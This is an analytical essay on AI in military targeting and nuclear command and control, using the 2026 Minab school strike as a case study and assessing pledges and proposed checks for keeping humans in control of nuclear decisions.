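At about 10:45 a.m. on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The death toll is uncertain. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's count of more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab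 Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a United Nations mission that reported 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

There is strong evidence against President Trump's claim that Iran was responsible. Just Security reports that missile fragments were consistent with Tomahawks, which only the United States is known to have used in the war. Two American officials told The Intercept (2026) that a preliminary military inquiry had found a "targeting error" in which American forces mistook the school for part of the Revolutionary Guard naval base next to it. One official said that Central Command, which ran the war, had used long outdated coordinates from another defence agency. Just Security traces the error to the Defense Intelligence Agency's coding of the target.

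According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder, an analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but the note did not reach the people planning the strike because the military's systems did not share it. Semafor reports that public information showed a school there and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance.

Planners may also have had a general warning about old data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites three CNN sources who said that the Pentagon's targeting platform contained repeated alerts to recheck outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If so, people working fast overrode useful warnings from the software.

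Egypt Independent reported that the inquiry's findings went to Central Command in April, and cited an official who attributed the later delay to failures going back years. More than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released the findings. Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) were still relying on the available evidence in November when they assessed, in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, whether the strike had broken the laws of war.

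### How much was AI to blame?

Nobody has shown that AI caused the strike. Semafor's sources blamed people, saying that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target. Officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI was one of several contributing causes, along with old satellite images and staff cuts. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI goes further than either account. EconoTimes reports Bloomberg's finding that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, but also quotes the retired general David Petraeus, who believes a person made the final decision.

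These accounts are compatible. If the database listed the school as a naval building, Maven could have recommended it as a target, and a person could have approved it after looking at the same entry. That approval would not have independently confirmed the target. A staff working more slowly from the same database might have made the same mistake.

AI could still have contributed by letting people plan more strikes than they could check. Suppose one database entry in 500 is dangerously out of date. A list of 1,000 targets would then contain two such entries. If it took 15 minutes to compare each target with a recent image and a public map, one analyst would need 250 hours to check the whole list, and a team of 50 would need five. The school was a fixed building, and the United States and Israel had chosen when to begin the war, so planners could have made this check before the strikes began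 unless they added the school at the last moment.

The military had also cut the staff most likely to check for civilians. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a Pentagon programme, launched in 2022, that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one. These cuts explain the missing checks more directly than anything the software is known to have done, although faster software may have made the cuts seem acceptable.

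*Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), found that civilian harm rose when the United States introduced early AI targeting in Somalia, and found no evidence that the technology reduced harm. This does not prove that AI caused the increase, because the first Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began.

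Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Palantir's upgrade similarly makes Maven re-examine intelligence before recommending a target. Software is well suited to comparing old and new satellite images and could have detected the school's new walls. It will help only if it has recent images and someone has the time and authority to stop a strike when it finds a discrepancy.

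### Who gets the saved minutes

In their 2024 article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Scharre and Depp argued that AI brings both opportunities and risks to nuclear command. One opportunity is that software can give leaders longer to think by processing warning data faster. James Johnson, a scholar of strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, is more pessimistic in *AI and the Bomb* (2023). He expects AI to shorten decision time because rivals will speed up too, and commanders on each side, fearing they will be too slow, will use any time saved to act sooner.

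The earlier example of a 15-minute submarine attack shows what each outcome would mean. If AI halved the six minutes that crews and officials need to assess the warning and brief the president, it would save three minutes.

| Minutes spent on | Without AI | Saved time goes to the president | Saved time goes to checks | Order goes out sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the launch | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
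| Assessment and briefing | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Extra checks | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| President's decision | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Sending and carrying out the order | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Left unused before impact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Scharre and Depp are right only if the software shortens the whole process, including the hard cases and the time people need to understand its answer. The saved time must also reach the president or the officers checking the alarm. This is plausible for missile warning, because better Russian software doesn't shorten a missile's flight time. A president also gains little by ordering a reply three minutes before he has to, apart from a margin against communications failures or an early impact.

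Johnson's argument is stronger for the hours before a launch. Suppose a truck carrying nuclear missiles stays in one place for an hour. An enemy who needs two hours to find and hit it will miss. If AI cuts those two hours to 40 minutes, the truck is in danger, and its owner has a reason to disperse missiles early or even to fire before losing them. Each side's software would then shorten the other side's time to decide. This would happen only if the enemy could find most of the trucks, or their owner believed it could. The danger matters less to a country with many submarines safely at sea.

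The Maven case supports Johnson's claim about how militaries use the time they save. Central Command used faster planning to process many targets, while the team that might have checked them shrank. The Minab strike is good evidence of how an attacking force behaves under pressure for results. It is weaker evidence of what a warning centre would do, because a warning crew gains nothing from finishing early, whereas an attacking force benefits from each extra target it hits.

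The Nuclear Biscuit raises a separate doubt about whether a president would use extra time well. Some participants chose an option quickly so that the experience would end, and Borger froze in his last few minutes. Three more minutes might help a president who had a specific question to ask, but they would be more useful to officers who knew how to compare the alarm with raw radar and satellite data.

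### Reserving time for checks

A military could write a rule that gives the saved time to those officers. It would first have to run exercises without the new software to time how long crews take to assess a warning and brief the president, then repeat them with the software, including alarms that are hard to explain. If the software saved three minutes, the rule would reserve those minutes for named checks, such as having an officer read the sensor data without the software's label and phone the radar site for its own account.

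During a real warning, the briefer would tell the president which checks were unfinished and the latest time he could decide. Nobody would ask him to choose a strike until the checks were complete or that deadline arrived. If the officers finished early, he would get the remaining minutes. In the false-alarm model, three more minutes would cut the number of unresolved alarms to about a fifth, assuming that checks take two minutes on average.

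The list of options could support the rule. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, recommend printing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page and in the same format as the strike options. The list would also need to show, next to "pause and verify", how long the president could wait and what he would lose by waiting longer.

The rule would fail if planners later treated the reserved minutes as spare and used them for something else. To prevent this, someone outside the warning command would have to repeat the timings regularly and report any lost minutes. The rule could not bind the president, who can order a launch at any point. It also could not create time when an attack left none, as with a missile fired from a submarine close to the coast.

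Officials may have hours to decide when no missiles are in the air, as in Burga's experiment. Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at STRATCOM and one of Slovic's co-authors, told NTI's *Risky Business* that procedures could then require the president to consult a wide range of advisers. He sees "little benefit to sole presidential authority" when time is not critical.

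## The pledge to keep humans in control and the checks proposed to make it work

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, lists statements by the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but none by Israel or North Korea. Many of these promises cover only the decision to launch. A president could keep such a promise even if software had filtered the warning data, drafted the intelligence estimates and ranked the options. Several groups have therefore proposed ways to check whether people can still judge the software's output. Their proposals address over-trust more than skill loss or lack of time.

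### What governments have promised

In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France made the broadest pledge, telling a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the pledge to warning and intelligence.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement does not cover the information that reaches a leader before that decision.

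In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, the US Congress made it American policy that AI must not weaken the principle that carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use requires "positive human actions". For example, two officers verify a launch order and act on it together. The principle does not cover the advice the president receives before deciding, and it sets no test that an AI system must pass.

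The Trump administration reaffirmed the policy in May 2026, telling that year's review conference that it would keep a human in the loop, in all cases, "for informing and executing the President's decisions". This wording is close to the 2022 pledge but omits "all actions critical to". Officials could read it as requiring one human somewhere in the process rather than a human at each critical step, though the change may just be loose drafting. On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it controllable. The Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026) reports that he also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomy in weapon systems. That directive may have little effect on warning and intelligence software, which is not a weapon.

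In December 2025 the UN General Assembly urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). According to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), those policies were to affirm that systems containing AI "will remain subject to human control and oversight" and would not start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. The resolution is not binding, but it covers the whole NC3 system and asks states to put the principle into practice, which most of the other texts do not.

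| Text | Information and advice | Decision to launch | Carrying out the order | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, 2022 | Covered | Implied | Covered | Political pledge |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Political statement |
| US defence act for 2025, principle on human action | Not covered | Assumes the president decides | Covered | Policy set in law |
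| UN General Assembly, 2025 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Recommendation |
| US report, May 2026 | Covered | Implied | Covered | Political pledge |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026, as Bessent described it | Not mentioned | "Major military actions" | Not mentioned | Spoken account |

Even the broad texts mean different things in different countries. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, points out that in China "NC3" mainly means the software and applications of technical command systems. The American definition also includes the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning and decision-making. A promise to keep NC3 under human control would therefore cover more in the United States than in China.

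### Russia, China and the talks in Shenzhen

Russia told the United Nations in December 2024 that it considers human control an important constraint on weapons with AI. It also opposed writing terms such as "meaningful human control", "reliability" and "explainability" into agreements, because international law does not define them clearly. In its 2026 report to the review conference, it said that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, under strict oversight by the top leadership. Su and colleagues also found that states lack shared definitions, but without any of those terms, other countries would have no standard for judging a Russian system.

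A promise of human involvement can still leave much to a machine. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes Perimeter, a Soviet system also called Dead Hand, which monitored for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory. If it could not reach the leadership, it automatically passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official who operated the system. A human would still have made the final decision, but the machine would have determined which human, and that official would probably have known little about the war beyond what the machine displayed.

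China stated in a November 2025 white paper that humans must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that weapons must stay under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". This wording covers disobedience by people or machines, but not a leader who gives an authorised order because of bad information. AI Frontiers gives a good reason to believe that China will not automate the launch decision: only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, may order a launch, and authoritarian leaders dislike handing such decisions to anyone. But the chairman still depends on others for information.

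In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he then spoke more narrowly of "major" military actions and operations.

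China's written account of the talks is less specific. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for ensuring that AI "always remains under human control", but the article does not mention military or nuclear decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

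Bessent had travelled with the president and may well have described the conversation accurately, but military planners would need more than a remark in a television interview to carry out the understanding. Neither account mentions nuclear weapons, so the Biden-Xi statement of 2024 remains the clearest nuclear commitment between the two countries. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation of AI at the time of the Shenzhen meeting, so binding rules look unlikely for now.

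### How a state could keep its promise and still be misled

Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, distinguishes nuclear command and control (the exercise of authority over the forces) from nuclear command, control and communications (the hardware and software through which leaders exercise it). The pledges tend to conflate the two. A promise about the launch decision protects the authority, but Shanahan thinks the most consequential risks may come from AI that speeds up decisions and shapes what commanders believe.

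Some of this AI is already in use. Kimball quotes Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help it interpret large amounts of data. His predecessor had said only that the command would use AI. Correll's statement makes it harder to argue that nuclear commands are holding back from using AI, though it does not show that AI is used in missile warning.

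In a hypothetical crisis, the president reads an AI-written intelligence summary and concludes that an attack is likely. A second program merges the sensor data and estimates a 94 per cent chance that missiles are on their way, and a third ranks one counterstrike first. The president picks it, and two officers verify the order and turn their keys. Every promise about the launch decision has been kept. The 2022 pledge may have been kept too, because an officer approved each program's output and was therefore "involved".

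A warning officer's control depends on whether she can find an error in the time she has. No government has defined control this way. Su and colleagues found broad agreement that humans must keep control, but no clear account of which actions they must control. A testable definition might require warning officers to reject a stated share of false assessments within the minutes a real attack would allow.

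### Testing crews together with the software

The most detailed plan for such tests is the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*. STRATCOM would write the framework with the Pentagon's policy and nuclear deterrence offices, its research agency DARPA, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office would then apply it. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, whose senior defence and energy officials approve requirements for nuclear weapons but now have little AI expertise.

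The testers would measure how often a model invents false content when it processes data like those it would handle in use. They would also have operators try it in realistic conditions, for example when the operators are "tired, distracted, or under pressure". Finally, they would attack the system, for instance by tampering with its training data, and observe how the software and its users respond.

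Testing tired and distracted people is the most valuable part of the plan. The contrast between Skitka's students and the Australian trainees suggests that busy people may be easier to mislead, so a test with rested officers with nothing else to do could make a system look much safer than it is.

The plan sets no pass mark, so officials could find that tired officers accept a third of the software's false alerts, record the result and install the system anyway. One possible rule is that officers using the software must not pass on more false alerts than officers without it. Testers would need a fair number of trials to apply such a rule. For example, if rested officers passed on 5 per cent of false alerts and tired officers 20 per cent, testers would need about 75 false alerts in each condition to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

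STRATCOM knows how crews work, but it would have a conflict of interest in testing software that it wants. The AI office could act as a check on STRATCOM if the office overcame the staff shortage that GAO found.

The framework directly addresses over-trust, and poor test results could expose bad training. The tests before installation would miss skill loss, because the officers taking part would have learned the job without the software. Detecting it would require testing their successors years later with the software turned off. Apart from testing people under pressure, the framework doesn't address decision time, and it has no rule such as one reserving the time the software saves for checks.

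### Independent reviews of the whole system

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams, a senior director at the organisation, proposes a wider check called a fail-safe review. Independent experts periodically examine a country's nuclear and related systems for ways in which an accident, a mistake or an unauthorised person could lead to nuclear use. Williams wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out reviews that take account of AI.

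Williams argues that AI may have undermined three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems mostly behave as their designers intended, that human judgement stays at the centre of decisions, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. Reviewers of AI systems would have to check each one. She also wants governments to find out where AI is already in use across the nuclear enterprise, including in intelligence analysis and cyber operations.

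This breadth is the main advantage over the risk framework. A reviewer who traced intelligence from the president's briefing back to its sources might have found the chatbot behind the false report about the Chinese ship, which a test of the warning software alone would have missed. The system would fail such a review if the reviewer found a way for one wrong AI output to reach a decision-maker without anyone comparing it with the original evidence.

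Reviews could cover all four human-factors risks, but their timing makes skill loss hard to catch. If officers serve for three years and reviewers come every five, the last officer who had worked without the software might leave two years before the next review. Developers may also update a model many times between reviews. Reviewers would need to set triggers for an early review, such as a new model or a fall in officers' scores when working without the software, and someone outside the command would have to watch for them.

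### Firebreaks, reports and warnings about bias

In November 2026, *Arms Control Today*, the Arms Control Association's magazine, discussed the gap between the broad principle of human launch authority and actual practice. The association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn that principle into operational safeguards. Daryl Kimball, the association's director, had already proposed several such safeguards.

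One proposed check is the "firebreak", an automatic barrier that stops a system from taking any step towards nuclear use without human approval. Nuclear-armed states would agree on firebreaks and their engineers would build them. Kimball's main example is keeping AI that assists early warning physically disconnected from launch equipment. Any connection that lets a signal pass from the software to a launcher would be a clear failure, and an inspector with full access could look for one.

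A firebreak would prevent accidents like the one over Karbala, where an order to make Patriot launchers ready caused one to fire. It would not stop a president from believing a false assessment, and the president connects the warning to the weapons. Separation alone reduces none of the four human-factors risks. Kimball's proposed ban on using AI to pick nuclear targets goes further because it would remove one source of machine advice from the president's briefing.

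Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to give up postures that call for prompt retaliation. This is the only proposal here that would lengthen the time available for a decision. It would not address over-trust, poor training or skill loss, although officers with hours to check an alarm could make up for some lost skill by calling in people who still had it. Waiting to retaliate could mean losing the land-based missiles, a possibility that previous American governments have been unwilling to accept in advance.

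*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) adds that military officials should report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and that independent auditors should check their practice. Departing from "best practices" would mean failing an audit, but nobody has yet written such practices for warning crews. Auditors who looked only at documents could miss a crew that followed every procedure and still approved whatever the software showed.

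In the workshop described earlier, the European Leadership Network tried a safeguard in which software displayed warnings about possible bias before each group discussed what to do. Command centres could add such prompts cheaply. They could judge the prompts a failure if groups that saw them accepted as many false assessments as groups that did not, a comparison the workshop did not make. Prompts might reduce over-trust, but they would not restore lost skills. They also take time to read, and people may stop noticing them.

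| Proposal | Over-trust | Poor training | Skill loss | Short decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-assessment framework | Tests for it | May expose it | Misses it | Tests people under pressure |
| Fail-safe reviews | Can cover it | Can cover it | May come too late | Can cover it |
| Firebreak between warning and launch | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Ban on AI targeting advice | Removes one source | No effect | Slows it among planners | May leave more work for people |
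| End of prompt retaliation | No direct effect | No effect | Makes it less dangerous | Removes most of the pressure |
| Prompts about bias | May reduce it | No effect | No effect | Use some of the time |

None of these proposals includes regular practice without the AI aid, and only a fail-safe review could be broad enough to require it. Officials could add this practice, along with training in which operators see the software fail.

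### Can anyone check a promise about software?

Secrecy is the most common objection to international rules. Governments will not let foreign inspectors read the code in a warning centre, and an inspector who saw it could not be sure that the same code was running the next day. Satellites can photograph missiles and silos, but they cannot show whether an officer habitually approves alerts without looking at the data. The Federation of American Scientists warns that countries may have no way to verify whether others keep humans in control.

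*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that an agreement reached now would stay relevant for years because militaries absorb AI slowly. This answers the objection that AI itself changes too fast for any agreement to last. In response to concerns about the role of private companies, the paper points out that many of the standards and testing methods are already public because the technology began as a commercial product. An agreement can therefore refer to them without exposing a secret programme.

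The point about public methods is useful because two governments could agree on how to test a crew with false alerts without showing each other the software or the results. The argument about slow absorption is less convincing for software that is already installed, because a contractor can replace the model behind a familiar screen without changing anything else. STRATCOM's description of AI as integral to its work also suggests that some commands absorb it quickly.

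Kimball doubts that the companies will solve the problem. He thinks governments cannot count on the men who lead these companies, and cites in support a July 2026 commentary by Oliver Meier for the European Leadership Network. But the companies know best how their models fail, so a government would have to require them to disclose test results when it bought the software.

Verification matters less for human-factors checks than for most arms control. Secretly building extra missiles may give a country an advantage over one that keeps its word, but secretly skipping tests of its own warning crews saves it some money and time while making it more likely to start a war by mistake. Each government therefore has a reason to test its crews whether or not its rivals do. A treaty would still help, because leaders would feel safer about taking time over an alarm if they believed the other side was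 doing so too.

### The cost in speed

Checks take time, both before a system enters service and during a crisis. The delay before service is easy to justify. Existing warning systems work and their errors are at least familiar, so a year of testing would rarely leave a country unable to detect an attack. The delay would be harder to justify if the new software fixed a known weakness, such as failure to track a new type of missile. In that case, officials could install the fix alone and keep testing the rest of the software.

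The objection is stronger when missiles may already be in the air. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that a president using AI should be compared with one who has only a few minutes and little help. An AI tool might let him compare the military effects and civilian deaths of several tailored options much more carefully than he can today, even if he would decide better still with many expert advisers and days to think.

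This is a good argument for using a program to estimate blast damage or fallout, because planners can check those estimates against known physics long before a crisis. The argument is weak for trusting the program to judge whether an attack is real or how an adversary will respond. There is little to check those judgments against, and Su and colleagues note how few nuclear crises there are to learn from. Better casualty estimates also would not help a president if the list of options left out not launching. Kimball's ban on AI targeting advice would rule out the useful estimates along with the dangerous recommendations. It would be better to permit consequence estimates that engineers have tested and to bar the software from ranking the options.

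*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also weighs the benefits of AI against its drawbacks. It argues that AI could help with planning and predictive maintenance, provided that governments put preventing catastrophe first and preserve human judgement in critical decisions.

### Why a government might want to automate

A government might not want humans in control, though the discussion so far has assumed that governments do and only struggle to achieve it. Schwartz and Horowitz describe one reason. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can reply in kind is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal and would break a strong taboo. Having a computer carry out the threat automatically would make it more believable, because the leader's fear or conscience could no longer stop the attack.

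Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in a survey experiment with members of the British parliament and the general public. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries, including Britain, if they came to Estonia's aid. Participants found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when it relied on an automated system. Schwartz and Horowitz call such systems incredibly dangerous and do not recommend them, but argue that a government set on conquest might find them tempting.

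A simple model shows why credibility has this effect. Suppose that a government would gain an amount B from helping an ally and lose an amount C if the nuclear threat came true, and that it puts the chance of that at p. Helping is worthwhile only if:

(1 − p) × B > p × C, which means p < B ÷ (B + C)

If the loss would be 99 times the gain, the government should help only while p, the chance that the threat is carried out, is below 1 per cent. It might put the chance that a human leader would carry out a suicidal threat at 0.2 per cent, and go ahead. If it believed that the chance was 90 per cent with a computer in control, it should back down.

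The same calculation applies to the country making the threat. If the harm it would suffer in a nuclear exchange is 99 times what it hopes to gain, it should not switch the system on unless the chance of a mistaken launch is below 1 per cent. That standard is demanding, given that American officers held four threat assessment conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, when nobody was attacking. Perimeter was meant to respond to an actual nuclear attack on Soviet territory, which is fairly easy to recognise. Software that had to detect whether NATO had "intervened" in Estonia would have to apply a much vaguer criterion, which might or might not cover a supply convoy or a cyberattack from an unknown source.

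An automated threat also has to be believed, but like the pledge of human control, it is hard to verify. A government cannot easily prove that its software will launch, or that nobody has kept a hidden switch to stop it. The survey participants read about a working system and had no reason to suspect such a switch. Real leaders would wonder whether the threat was a bluff, although they might not dare to test it.

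Retaliation is a more defensible use of automation. Schwartz and Horowitz note that Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have called for an American version of Dead Hand, which would ensure a response if a surprise attack killed the leadership. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former US officials discuss why Russia might need an automated chain of command when the United States does not. The case for an American system is weak as long as submarines at sea can survive an attack and other officials can take over if the president is killed. A country that feared losing both its leaders and its weapons would have a stronger case, but it would also be the most likely to mistake a false alarm for a real attack.

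The pledges are therefore most clearly useful against deliberate automation. A state would plainly break the Biden-Xi formula if it handed the launch decision to software, but not if its officers trusted their screens too much. To rule out a modern Perimeter as well, governments would have to promise that a machine will never decide which human receives the authority to launch, and none of the texts quoted here contains that promise.
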